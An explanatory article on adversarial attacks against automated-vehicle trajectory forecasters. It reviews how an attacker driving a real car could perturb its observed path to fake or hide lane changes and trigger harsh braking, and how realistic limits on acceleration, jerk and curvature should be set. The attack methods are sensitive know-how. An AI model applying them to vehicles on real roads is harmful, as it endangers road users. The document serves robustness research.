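# Physical realism in adversarial attacks on trajectory prediction

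## How a driven vehicle can mislead a motion forecaster

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the part of an automated vehicle's software that estimates where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. The planning software uses these estimates to choose the vehicle's path. The forecaster is usually a neural network that predicts each road user's likely path from a short record of their recent positions. An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to that record that makes the prediction wrong.

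Researchers have easily found such changes. As recently as March 2026, *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) described even state-of-the-art forecasters as highly vulnerable to mildly altered inputs. Most of the evidence, though, comes from altering coordinates in a recorded dataset. On a road, someone has to drive the altered path, within the limits of the vehicle's engine and tyres, while another vehicle's sensors observe it. Physical realism concerns how much of the vulnerability remains under those conditions.

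### What a forecaster receives and returns

nuScenes is a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes that expert drivers recorded in Boston and Singapore. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), the cameras ran at 12 Hz and the lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) at 20 Hz. The team kept one well-aligned frame from each sensor every half second (2 Hz). Human annotators then drew boxes around the road users in these frames and linked the boxes into tracks.

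The forecaster usually receives a road user's last 4 positions, which span 1.5 seconds, and predicts the next 12, which reach 6 seconds ahead. Each position is a pair of coordinates in metres. Many forecasters also use speed or heading, which software computes from the positions, and some use a map of the lanes. The four positions and the quantities computed from them make up the history. Other benchmarks use different time spans. For example, Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge provides one second of past movement and requires a forecast of the next eight.

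If $X$ is the original history and $\tilde X$ the altered one, the perturbation is $\delta = \tilde X - X$. In the nuScenes case it is just eight numbers, two for each of the four positions. Shifting a position also changes the speed and heading that the software derives from it.

Two distances measure how wrong a forecast is. Write $p_k$ for the predicted position at step $k$ and $y_k$ for the position that the road user actually reached. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are then

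$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12}\lVert p_k - y_k\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert p_{12} - y_{12}\rVert .$$

Suppose a car drives straight and the forecast drifts a further 0.3 m sideways at each of 12 steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is 3.6 m, about the width of a lane, and the average displacement error (ADE) is 1.95 m. Neither number shows the direction of the error. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) therefore also measured the average error towards the left, right, front and rear in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, an early and influential study of these attacks. They took an average deviation of more than half a lane width, about 1.85 m, to mean that the last predicted position is probably in another lane.

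The miss rate is the share of forecasts whose error exceeds a chosen threshold, and the off-road rate is the share that leaves the drivable area. Miss rates depend heavily on how the experimenter counts misses. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao et al., 2022) and *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan et al., 2026) both tested Trajectron++, a widely used forecaster, with maps on nuScenes scenes. Without any attack, their ADEs are close, at 1.88 m and 1.99 m, but their miss rates are 35.1% and 2%. Different thresholds or definitions are a more likely explanation for a gap that wide than differences between the forecasters, so a miss rate under attack means little without the unattacked rate from the same study.

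### An attacker who can only drive

Under the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do), the attacker controls one vehicle near the ego vehicle, the automated vehicle under attack, and drives it along a path computed beforehand, perhaps using software. The attacker cannot edit anything inside the ego vehicle, so the altered history comes from the ego vehicle's own cameras, lidar and tracking software as they observe the attacker's vehicle.

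Misleading a forecaster by driving a real car differs from sensor spoofing or jamming, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classes as attacks on perception. The sensors can work perfectly and the history can be a true record of what the other car did, with the error arising only in the forecast. This limits the attacker, because the car must actually have been at every position in the altered history at the recorded time. Dataset experiments usually start from tracks that annotators checked by hand, whereas a vehicle in traffic has only its tracker's live estimates.

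Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster predicts a lane change for a car that is driving straight. They used GRIP++, a forecaster that represents interactions between road users as a graph, on Apolloscape, a dataset of urban driving. The car travels alongside the ego vehicle, and before the attack the forecast is off by only 0.18 m to the side. A search then shifts the car's positions by at most 0.5 m over three seconds to push the forecast left, which raises the average leftward error to 1.27 m. In the first few frames, the predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's path.

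Zhang and colleagues worked out the response from the open-source planning code of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The ego vehicle would try to stop short of the crossing point, braking at up to 12 m/s², which exceeds both the acceleration of gravity and the software's own maximum for normal driving. On a motorway, a following driver could easily rear-end it. They also reproduced a fake lane change against Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator. Apollo used a different forecaster with two seconds of history at 10 Hz, and the simulated vehicle again braked. Both demonstrations took place in software, so they show how the ego vehicle would respond to such a history, but not whether a real car could produce it.

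The leftward error in this example is 1.27 m, below the 1.85 m that Zhang and colleagues regard as the likely point of real-world impact. The error still mattered because the forecast crossed the ego vehicle's path at a bad moment. A large ADE may have no consequence if the road is empty.

The same method can hide a manoeuvre. In another case, the attacker-driven vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane while the forecasts still show it going straight. The ego vehicle's software registers the lane change 2.5 seconds late.

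Forecasters make a new prediction at every time step, so misleading one for several seconds is harder than misleading it once. Consecutive forecasts use overlapping histories, so a position that worsens one forecast also appears in the input to the next few, where a different position might have caused more error. On Apolloscape, white-box attacks on a single forecast raised the ADE by an average of 239% across three forecasters. When Zhang and colleagues required the effect to last for three seconds of successive forecasts, the increase was 142%.

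### Finding the path

The attacker's method for finding a harmful path depends on their access to the forecaster. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can calculate how slightly moving any past position would change the forecast error. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit position histories and observe the resulting forecasts.

An attack can still be effective without access to the forecaster's parameters. Zhang and colleagues ran a black-box search in which ten candidate perturbations repeatedly move towards the best ones found so far. On Apolloscape, it did about as much damage as the white-box search, although it used larger perturbations. The search was probably effective because it had only a small number of coordinates to set, whereas an image would have many thousands of values.

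Li and colleagues' *DTP-Attack* uses only yes-or-no feedback on whether the forecast's error exceeds a set threshold. The search starts from an altered history that causes such an error, then moves that history back towards the original while keeping the error above the threshold, with at most 1,000 queries per scene. But computing the feedback requires comparing the forecast with the true future. An attacker in traffic sees neither the forecast nor the feedback, only whether the ego vehicle brakes or swerves, so black-box access in these experiments amounts to having a copy of the forecaster to practise on.

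An attacker without a copy of the target forecaster could compute the path on another forecaster and hope that it also misleads the target. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the error on Trajectron++ was only about 16% of the error on the forecaster they had used to compute the path. For FQA, a simpler network, the figure was above 60%. Cao and colleagues assume white-box access throughout, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it means that their error figures are for a very well-informed attacker.

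The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent. It begins with a perturbation of zero, or a small random one, adds it to the history and runs the forecaster. A loss $L$ scores the result. For an attack on accuracy the loss is the negative of the ADE, so a lower loss means a worse forecast. The search takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\hat\delta = \delta - \alpha\,\nabla_\delta L .$$

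The step may carry the perturbation outside the permitted set $C$, so the search replaces it with the nearest member of that set:

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \underset{v \in C}{\arg\min}\,\lVert v - \hat\delta\rVert .$$

If the only rule is a deviation bound of 1 m, this second operation moves any position more than 1 m from the original straight back toward it until they are 1 m apart. Cao and colleagues repeat the cycle for 30 rounds, while Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, use 100.

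The gradient step does not account for what a car can physically do, so those limits must be built into the set of permitted perturbations, the penalties added to the loss, or the choice of what to perturb (for example, recorded positions or the acceleration and steering that produced them). If none of these reflects the limits, the search will return whichever sequence of points most worsens the forecast, even if no car could drive it.

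### Four requirements inside the word "realistic"

Papers on these attacks describe their trajectories as realistic, natural or plausible. These words refer to at least four requirements, and a path can meet any one of them but fail another.

A path is kinematically feasible if it requires only speeds, accelerations and turns that the vehicle can produce. A family car cannot gain 10 m/s in half a second or pivot on the spot. Feasibility is a purely mechanical question, though the exact limits depend on the vehicle and the data.

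An altered path can be drivable and still spoil the test if it leaves the driver unable to do what the original driver did next. In their 2025 paper, Schumann and colleagues describe a car whose driver wants to hide an upcoming left turn across the ego vehicle's path. An attack alters the car's approach, and the forecaster predicts that the car will not turn. If the altered approach has left the car moving too fast or too badly placed to turn, the forecast is right, but the experimenter still compares it with the recorded left turn and scores a large error and a successful attack. Manoeuvre consistency rules this out by requiring that the original manoeuvre remain possible after the altered history. Cao and colleagues raise the related concern that, after a large alteration, nobody can tell whether the forecast changed because the forecaster is fragile or because the history now implies different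 behaviour.

A trajectory can be physically possible and still look unusual. A driver could switch between braking and accelerating every half-second, stay in lane and arrive well placed for the next manoeuvre, but few people drive that way, and a simple filter might flag it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their adversarial trajectories changed acceleration often, which only a small fraction of normal trajectories do.

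The attacker has to drive the planned path accurately, and the ego vehicle has to observe it accurately. If the attacker's steering error or the tracker's measurement error is as large as the perturbation, the forecaster receives a different history from the one the search computed. The attacker also has to plan the path in advance, guessing what the surrounding traffic will do.

Zhang and colleagues use "naturalness" to cover two of these, obeying physical rules and avoiding reckless driving. Li and colleagues go further in *DTP-Attack* and use closeness to the original path in place of physical limits, arguing that plausibility will "emerge naturally" from it. Yet they count an attack as successful only if the result also satisfies a separate vehicle model, a check that would be redundant if closeness were enough.

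### Why a limit on size is not enough

The reliance on closeness comes from attacks on image classifiers, which usually allow each pixel to change by only a small amount. This rule works tolerably well for images because pixels can change independently. If one becomes slightly brighter and its neighbour slightly darker, the image still looks like the original. A deviation bound applies the same rule to a car's positions, but successive positions depend on each other because the car has to get from each one to the next in the time available.

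The arithmetic is short. With a time step $\Delta t$, the usual estimate of acceleration from three successive positions is

$$a_k = \frac{x_{k+1} - 2x_k + x_{k-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Acceleration can be estimated from three consecutive positions spaced $\Delta t$ apart. If an attack can move each position by up to $\varepsilon$, it can change this estimate by up to $4\varepsilon/\Delta t^2$. The largest change occurs when the outer two positions shift one way and the middle one shifts the other way. At the nuScenes rate of 2 Hz, a bound of 1 m allows an extra 16 m/s². At 10 Hz, the same bound allows 400 m/s², and a bound of 10 cm allows 40 m/s².

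Limiting how far an attack can move each recorded position does not ensure that a car could drive the resulting path. Schumann and colleagues (2025) altered positions recorded at 10 Hz by up to 0.9 m, a limit chosen to keep a 1.7 m wide car inside a 3.5 m wide lane. When the attack targeted average displacement error (ADE), the altered positions were on average less than 0.2 m from the originals. The car stayed in its lane, but no car could have driven the path, because its average acceleration was 53 m/s², against 0.5 m/s² in the original data, and its average curvature corresponded to a turning radius of less than 5 cm.

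The bound also fails to preserve the manoeuvre. In the nuScenes setting, a car travelling straight at 10 m/s has positions 5 m apart. If an attack shifts the second-last position half a metre to the right and the last one half a metre to the left, the final segment points about 11 degrees to the left. The car then appears to be moving sideways at 2 m/s, fast enough to cover half a lane width in under a second. A lane change is a reasonable prediction from this history, and a driver who really was in that state would have to steer back sharply to carry on straight.

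Nor does size separate ordinary movement from strange movement, since a gentle half-metre drift and a half-metre zigzag can have the same largest deviation.

A tighter bound on the perturbation makes an attack harder for a car to execute and for the ego vehicle to observe. Attacks on image files don't have this problem, because the file stores even a small perturbation exactly. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on Apolloscape with a bound of only 0.2 m still raised the ADE by 86%. To reproduce one of these attacks on a road, the attacker would have to keep the car on its computed path with an error well below 20 cm, and the ego vehicle's tracker would have to measure the car's position at least as accurately.

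## Choosing limits on speed, acceleration and curvature

To keep only paths that a car could drive, a robustness test needs limits on speed, acceleration, jerk and curvature in addition to a deviation bound. Trajectory datasets often record only positions, so the tester has to compute everything else. Published limits also differ. Zhang and colleagues set a bound on longitudinal acceleration that is nearly seven times as high for one dataset as for another.

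### Computing the quantities from positions

Let $p_k = (x_k, y_k)$ be the position at sample $k$ and $\Delta t$ the time between samples. Speed $v$ is the distance covered per second, and heading $\theta$ is the direction of travel, in radians:

$$v_k = \frac{\lVert p_{k+1} - p_k\rVert}{\Delta t}, \qquad \theta_k = \operatorname{atan2}(y_{k+1}-y_k,\; x_{k+1}-x_k).$$

Longitudinal acceleration $a$ is the rate at which speed changes, so braking makes it negative. Curvature $\kappa$ is the change in heading per metre travelled, which is the reciprocal of the turning radius:

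$$a_k = \frac{v_{k+1}-v_k}{\Delta t}, \qquad \kappa_k = \frac{\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k}{v_k\,\Delta t}.$$

On a bend the car also accelerates sideways, towards the inside of the curve. This lateral acceleration depends on speed and curvature together. Jerk $j$ is the rate of change of acceleration:

$$a^{\text{lat}}_k = v_k^2\,\kappa_k, \qquad j_k = \frac{a_{k+1}-a_k}{\Delta t}.$$

A car recorded at 2 Hz might have the positions (0, 0), (5, 0), (10, 0.5) and (14.5, 1.5), in metres. Its speeds are then 10, 10.05 and 9.22 m/s, so its longitudinal accelerations are 0.10 and −1.66 m/s² and its longitudinal jerk is −3.5 m/s³. Its heading changes from 0° to 5.7° and then to 12.5°, which gives curvatures of 0.020 and 0.024 1/m and lateral accelerations of 2.0 and 2.4 m/s². A four-position history therefore gives three speeds, two longitudinal and two lateral accelerations, and a single longitudinal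 jerk.

The curvature formula is unreliable for slow cars. At 1 m/s and 2 Hz, successive positions are half a metre apart, so a sideways error of 10 cm in one of them produces an apparent curvature of about 0.8 1/m, a turning radius of 1.3 m. For a stationary car, the formula divides by zero. Reversing also causes errors, because a car that stops and backs up seems to spin round on the spot. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) avoid this by treating any heading change of more than 90° between samples as a change from forward to reverse, which changes the sign of the speed.

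### How small shifts become large accelerations

On a straight road, moving only the middle one of three positions by a distance $d$ changes the acceleration estimate by $2d/\Delta t^2$, half the change that is possible when all three can move. Jerk needs four positions:

$$j = \frac{x_{k+2} - 3x_{k+1} + 3x_k - x_{k-1}}{\Delta t^3}.$$

The largest weight is now 3, so moving one position by $d$ changes the jerk by up to $3d/\Delta t^3$. The effect of a 20 cm shift depends heavily on the sampling rate:

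| Sampling rate | Largest change in acceleration | Largest change in jerk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Hz | 1.6 m/s² | 4.8 m/s³ |
| 5 Hz | 10 m/s² | 75 m/s³ |
| 10 Hz | 40 m/s² | 600 m/s³ |

The shift in position looks like moderate braking at a sampling rate of 2 Hz but requires four times the acceleration of gravity at 10 Hz. A limit of 2 m/s² therefore restricts individual positions much more tightly at 10 Hz than at 2 Hz.

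Measurement noise grows in the same way. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in acceleration has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$, and the error in jerk has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}\,\sigma/\Delta t^3$. A position error of 5 cm, which is small for a vehicle seen from another moving vehicle, adds 0.5 m/s² of noise to the acceleration at 2 Hz and 12 m/s² at 10 Hz. Real trackers smooth their output, so errors in neighbouring samples are correlated and the noise is smaller than these formulas give.

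Traffic researchers found implausible accelerations in recorded trajectories well before anyone attacked a trajectory predictor. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) reported that two thirds of all accelerations in one dataset from NGSIM, a collection of American motorway trajectories extracted from video, lay beyond ±3 m/s². In an example track, the driver seemed to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) found that over 11% of accelerations in a different NGSIM sample lay outside the same range. Both works attribute these values to measurement or data processing rather than to driving. Zhang and colleagues noticed rapid switching in their adversarial trajectories too, so limits fitted to noisy data may admit the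 same pattern that an attack produces.

The usual remedy is to smooth the positions before computing anything from them, as *Beyond Lanes* (2026) does with trajectories taken from video. The choice of smoothing method matters more with each differentiation. *Second-order models and traffic data from mobile sensors* (2012) applied two methods to NGSIM tracks and found that the results differed more for acceleration than for speed, and most for jerk, so a jerk limit set from smoothed data depends on the smoothing method as well as on the car.

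A lower sampling rate also reduces noise, but it hides real movement. The 2 Hz estimate is a weighted average of the car's acceleration over one second, so if a car brakes at 8 m/s² for a quarter of a second, the estimate reaches at most 3.5 m/s². Because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, an estimate above the limit proves, with exact positions, that the car would have to break the limit at some moment. An estimate below the limit does not prove that the car stays within it between samples. Cao and colleagues make this point about nuScenes and therefore fit a denser path through the recorded positions before estimating acceleration and curvature.

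### Limits from dataset statistics

Zhang and colleagues take their limits from the data. They compute the mean and standard deviation of speed, of longitudinal and lateral acceleration, and of the rate of change of each acceleration, over all trajectories in the test dataset. An altered trajectory may not go beyond the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. They also checked by hand that the bounds were physically reasonable, and they include three unaltered positions on either side of the altered stretch so that an attack cannot hide a jump where the two meet. The bounds are:

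| Dataset and rate | Speed (m/s) | Longitudinal acceleration (m/s²) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Longitudinal jerk (m/s³) | Lateral jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape, 2 Hz | 21.078 | 9.914 | 1.912 | 16.836 | 3.154 |
| NGSIM, 5 Hz | 20.830 | 1.455 | 0.620 | 1.955 | 0.925 |
| nuScenes, 2 Hz | 17.198 | 2.550 | 0.936 | 3.914 | 1.070 |

The physical abilities of cars cannot explain these differences. A car at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) exceeds all three speed bounds. The Apolloscape acceleration bound permits emergency braking at any moment, while the NGSIM bound rules out fairly ordinary braking. The NGSIM bound of 1.455 m/s² must have come from data much smoother than the raw NGSIM recordings. If two thirds of the raw accelerations lie beyond ±3 m/s² and their mean is near zero, three standard deviations come to more than 7 m/s².

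The bounds and the sampling rate together determine what kind of perturbation an attack can use. If the original car moves at a steady speed and the attack shifts a single position along the road, the jerk bound limits the shift to 70 cm on Apolloscape, 16 cm on nuScenes and 5 mm on NGSIM. A gradual drift spread over many positions can go further, up to the separate deviation bound of 1 m. But a large shift of a single position is possible on Apolloscape and not on NGSIM, so differences in attack results across the three datasets partly reflect these limits.

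Cao and colleagues argue that dataset statistics are too coarse to serve as limits, citing a maximum acceleration in nuScenes of over 20 m/s², whereas a top sports car manages about 10 m/s². This example doesn't apply to the bound that Zhang and colleagues report, because they use three standard deviations rather than the maximum, which gives 2.550 m/s² for nuScenes. It does show that individual tracks can contain large errors. At 2 Hz, one position has to be misplaced by 2.5 m to create an acceleration of 20 m/s² in a car moving at constant velocity. An error that large suggests a faulty annotation, such as a box that jumped or a track that switched to another vehicle, rather than ordinary jitter.

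*trajdata* (2023), a software library that puts many trajectory datasets into one format, compared how often vehicles exceeded 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), a standard threshold for harsh acceleration. Such events were rare in every dataset (under 1%), but they were most common in Waymo, Lyft and nuScenes, which use sensors mounted on vehicles, and orders of magnitude rarer in INTERACTION, which drones filmed. *trajdata* attributes the gap to the drones' better view, though some of it may reflect different roads and drivers. The Lyft and Waymo data also contain speeds of more than 60 m/s (216 km/h).

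Cao and colleagues' stronger objection is that none of the five bounds limits curvature. A lateral acceleration bound of 0.936 m/s² is strict at high speed, but at 1 m/s it permits a curvature of 0.94 m⁻¹, a turning radius of about a metre. When they ran the attack on nuScenes with its original bounds, between 9% and 14% of the altered trajectories exceeded a realistic curvature limit, depending on the forecaster. Adding a curvature limit and replacing the other bounds eliminated these violations.

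Zhang and colleagues also assume that accelerations follow a normal distribution, in which case the three-standard-deviation range would cover about 99.7% of them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Statistical Characteristics of Driver Acceleration Behavior and Its Probability Model*, using 121,951 km of everyday driving recorded at 10 Hz. The data came from 32 drivers in Shanghai who used instrumented cars for three months. A normal distribution fitted poorly because most values lay close to zero, but many more were large than it would predict. A heavy-tailed Pareto distribution described braking, accelerating and steering best.

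In their fitted curves, three standard deviations, measured around zero, come to about 2.2 m/s² for braking and 1.1 m/s² for lateral acceleration, close to the nuScenes bounds in the table. But about 1.7% of values lie beyond those points, roughly six times the share under a normal distribution. The rule therefore excludes a good deal of real driving when the data are clean, and outliers widen the bound when the data are noisy.

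Parked and waiting cars distort the rule in the other direction, because they add many zeros to the data. *trajdata* found that 17.5% of road users in nuScenes and 53.6% in Waymo were stationary. If over half the accelerations are zero, the standard deviation is about a third lower than it would be for the moving vehicles alone.

Percentiles are safer than standard deviations because they do not assume a particular distribution and a few outliers barely change them. The most extreme values in the data are the worst basis for limits. Limits can fail badly when the data include unusual events. Schumann and colleagues applied the attack of Zhang and colleagues with bounds derived from L-GAP, a set of left turns from a driving simulator. The altered histories still had an average acceleration of 49 m/s², only slightly below the 53 m/s² under a deviation bound alone. Schumann and colleagues attribute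 this to collisions in the dataset, which contain accelerations and curvatures far outside normal driving.

### Limits from the vehicle

Physics sets some limits that do not depend on the driving recorded in the dataset. On a level road, tyre friction limits a car's total acceleration to $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The coefficient is roughly 0.8 to 1 on dry asphalt, which allows 8 to 10 m/s², but can be near 0.1 on ice, which allows about 1 m/s².

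Braking can use all of this grip, but speeding up also needs engine power. A 1,500 kg car with 100 kW at the wheels, travelling at 20 m/s, can accelerate at no more than 3.3 m/s², even before air resistance. A symmetrical limit of ±8 m/s² is therefore reasonable for braking but far too high for acceleration at such speeds.

A car's tightest turn depends on how far its front wheels can steer. For a car with 2.7 m between its axles and front wheels turned 30°, simple geometry gives a curvature of $\tan 30° / 2.7 \approx 0.21$ 1/m, a radius of just under 5 m. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), which searches for manoeuvres by other vehicles that make a self-driving system fail, uses a similar limit of ±0.2 1/m.

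Jerk has no equally simple upper limit. If full braking at 8 m/s² builds up over 0.2 seconds, the jerk is 40 m/s³, ten times the nuScenes bound of Zhang and colleagues. A jerk limit of a few m/s³ therefore excludes emergency braking, which cars can do.

### Limits from ordinary driving

Drivers normally use only a small part of what the vehicle can do. In *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018), the upper limit of drivers' acceleration while following another car averaged 0.72 m/s² on highways and 1.19 m/s² on local roads. According to *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024), on bends at more than 50 km/h, normal drivers find lateral accelerations above 4 m/s² unpleasant and avoid them. Liu and colleagues found that in everyday driving, the strongest braking, accelerating and steering occurred between 5 and 10 m/s, with gentler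 driving at lower and higher speeds.

In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) exposed 23 people in a moving simulator to peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s² and jerks of 0.5 to 15 m/s³. These ranges are useful for designing a comfortable ride, but they don't limit an attacker, who can tolerate discomfort.

*AdvSim* limits longitudinal acceleration to ±2 m/s² and lateral acceleration to ±3 m/s². These values fall between comfort limits and physical limits. Wang and colleagues call their bounds realistic but do not derive them. The choice of limits should depend on what the test is meant to show. To show that a car *could* produce the history, a tester needs limits based on the vehicle and the road surface. To show that the history would pass as normal traffic, the tester needs percentiles of ordinary driving, preferably at a similar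 speed and on a similar type of road. If an attack fails under comfort limits, a more aggressive but still drivable attack may succeed.

### Absolute limits and limits on the change

An absolute limit applies to the altered value itself, whatever the original car was doing. A relative limit applies to the difference between the altered and original values. Schumann and colleagues combine them. If $\delta_a$ and $\delta_\kappa$ are the changes to acceleration and curvature at one time step, they require

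$$\max(-2,\; a_{\min}-a) \le \delta_a \le \min(2,\; a_{\max}-a),$$

$$\max(-0.05,\; -0.2-\kappa) \le \delta_\kappa \le \min(0.05,\; 0.2-\kappa).$$

Accelerations are in m/s² and curvatures in 1/m, and $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest accelerations in the dataset. A car going straight can reach a curvature of up to 0.05 1/m, which is a turning radius of 20 m. A car already turning with a curvature of 0.17 1/m can increase it by only 0.03 1/m before reaching the absolute limit of 0.2 1/m.

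The relative limit keeps the attack near the original driving. Under an absolute limit of ±8 m/s² alone, a gently cruising car could alternate between full braking and full acceleration, which a relative limit of ±2 m/s² prevents. But errors in the original track shift the relative limit. If noise gives the recorded car an acceleration of 12 m/s², a relative limit of ±2 m/s² alone allows 14 m/s².

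Noise can also make the two limits contradict each other. Suppose the estimated curvature of a slow car is 0.3 1/m. Meeting the absolute limit requires reducing it by at least 0.1 1/m, but the relative limit allows a reduction of at most 0.05 1/m, so no value satisfies both. Schumann and colleagues avoid this conflict for acceleration by using the dataset's extremes, which every original track satisfies by definition, but those extremes include the collisions. A better rule, which they suggest for future work, is to set the absolute limit at a percentile of the data and raise it only for samples where the original already exceeds it. The attack can then never exceed the percentile by more than the recorded car did.

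Schumann and colleagues took their relative limits of ±2 m/s² and ±0.05 1/m from Cao and colleagues, who state in their supplementary material that they follow the values in *AdvSim*. In *AdvSim*, however, ±2 m/s² is an absolute limit on acceleration, and 0.05 limits how fast curvature may change over time. If that figure is per second, a driver needs four seconds to go from straight ahead to the tightest turn. Under the later version, curvature can go from −0.05 to +0.05 1/m between two samples 0.1 seconds apart, a rate 20 times as high. In a car with 2.7 m between its axles, the front wheels would have to turn about 15° in that time. With a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, this means turning the steering wheel well over 200°. A limit on curvature therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the steering rate.

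### Curvature and speed together

The *AdvSim* cap on lateral acceleration has no counterpart in the limits of Schumann and colleagues. Lateral acceleration grows with the square of speed, so a curvature that is harmless in a car park is impossible on a main road. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a curvature of 0.05 1/m needs $15^2 \times 0.05 = 11.25$ m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. The next table compares this with the largest curvature that tyres allow when $\mu$ is 0.8:

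| Speed | Lateral acceleration at 0.05 1/m | Lateral acceleration at 0.2 1/m | Largest curvature with $\mu = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.25 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 0.31 1/m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 20 m/s² | 0.078 1/m |
| 15 m/s | 11.25 m/s² | 45 m/s² | 0.035 1/m |
| 25 m/s | 31.25 m/s² | 125 m/s² | 0.013 1/m |

At 5 m/s, steering limits curvature more tightly than grip does, since a car cannot exceed about 0.2 1/m. From a little over 6 m/s, grip is the tighter limit. Leaving out the grip limit probably did little harm in the L-GAP experiments, where the cars were approaching or making a left turn and the altered histories had average curvatures of only 0.005 to 0.007 1/m. On motorway data, the same limits would allow turns that no car could make.

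Braking and cornering also draw on the same grip, so separate limits can both hold while the combination fails. The tyre-grip check, which engineers call the friction circle, combines the two accelerations at every time step:

$$\sqrt{a_k^2 + \left(v_k^2\,\kappa_k\right)^2} \;\le\; \mu g .$$

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² while travelling at 15 m/s on a curvature of 0.03 1/m has a lateral acceleration of 6.75 m/s². The braking and lateral accelerations are each below the 7.85 m/s² that $\mu = 0.8$ allows, but together they come to 8.4 m/s², so the car would slide. The *AdvSim* limits need no separate check on combined acceleration on a dry road, because their largest combination, 2 m/s² of braking with 3 m/s² of cornering, comes to 3.6 m/s². The Apolloscape bounds of Zhang and colleagues need this check because they permit a combined acceleration of 10.1 m/s².

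The circle describes the limits of the tyres' grip, and ordinary drivers stay well inside it. When Liu and colleagues plotted longitudinal against lateral acceleration, the data filled a four-sided region that extended further for braking than for speeding up. They note that non-professional drivers tend to brake before they steer, whereas experts can learn to do both at once. An attacker could train a driver or use software, so the full circle remains the right limit for feasibility.

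The value of $\mu$ should match the conditions under which the attack is supposed to work, and reporting it lets others repeat the check for a wet road. Running the check on the unaltered tracks first also helps. Real cars drove those paths, so nearly all failures there come from measurement noise. If there are many, the tester needs to smooth the data before using the check to judge an attack.

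## Limiting the perturbed positions directly

Zhang and colleagues let the search move the recorded coordinates, then shrink the changes until the path meets every limit the tester has chosen. In March 2026, Li and colleagues relied on closeness to the original path instead of physical limits. Both attacks change positions directly, so each coordinate can move independently of its neighbours unless a limit prevents it.

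### The search attack

Later papers call the method of Zhang and colleagues "search". One run goes as follows:

1. Start with a random shift for every position in the history.
2. Add the shifts to the original positions, recompute speed, acceleration and jerk, and compare each value with its limit. Compare each shift with the deviation bound.
3. If any check fails, multiply the whole perturbation by the largest factor θ between 0 and 1 that makes every check pass.
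4. Run the forecaster on the altered history and compute the loss.
5. Take a gradient step that worsens the forecast, and return to step 2.

The run lasts up to 100 rounds and returns the most damaging perturbation. In symbols, with $X$ the original history and $\delta$ the perturbation, step 3 computes

$$\theta = \max\{\,t \in [0,1] : X + t\,\delta \text{ satisfies every limit}\,\}.$$

The default deviation bound is 1 m. A car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has (3.7 − 1.7)/2 = 1 m of space on each side, so a shift of up to 1 m keeps it in its lane. This reasoning holds only for a car of that width that starts in the centre. A car 40 cm off-centre could cross the line by 40 cm, and a centred lorry 2.5 m wide has only 60 cm on each side. The bound also applies to shifts along the road, where lane width is irrelevant.

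The article names the five limited quantities but gives no formulas. Anyone repeating the test should take the formulas from the released code, because the choice of formula affects which paths pass. Cao and colleagues, for instance, say the attack limits the rate of change of heading, whereas Zhang and colleagues list lateral acceleration. The examples below use the ordinary difference formulas from the previous section.

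### How one violation shrinks every shift

Suppose a car drives straight at a steady speed and the search moves one of its positions 1 m sideways. At 2 Hz, this implies a lateral acceleration of $2 \times 1/0.5^2 = 8$ m/s². The nuScenes limit is 0.936 m/s², so θ can be at most 0.936/8, or about 0.12. The implied jerk is $3 \times 1/0.5^3 = 24$ m/s³ against a limit of 1.070 m/s³, which reduces θ to about 0.045 and the shift to about 4.5 cm.

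A single factor applies to all the positions, including those that caused no violation. The next table starts from a smooth sideways drift that passes the nuScenes limits and then adds 20 cm to one shift:

| Perturbation | Sideways shifts of the four positions (cm) | Largest lateral jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth drift | 13, 26, 26, 13 | 1.04 |
| Drift with one larger shift | 13, 46, 26, 13 | 5.84 |
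| The same after rescaling (θ = 0.183) | 2.4, 8.4, 4.8, 2.4 | 1.07 |

Reducing only the second shift, from 46 to 26 cm, would have made the perturbation permissible, but rescaling removes more than four fifths of every shift. Standard projected gradient descent would return the permitted perturbation nearest to the attempted one. That perturbation is at most 20 cm away, the distance to the smooth drift, while the rescaled one is 46 cm away. Rescaling can therefore make the search miss drivable attacks that do more damage than the one it returns.

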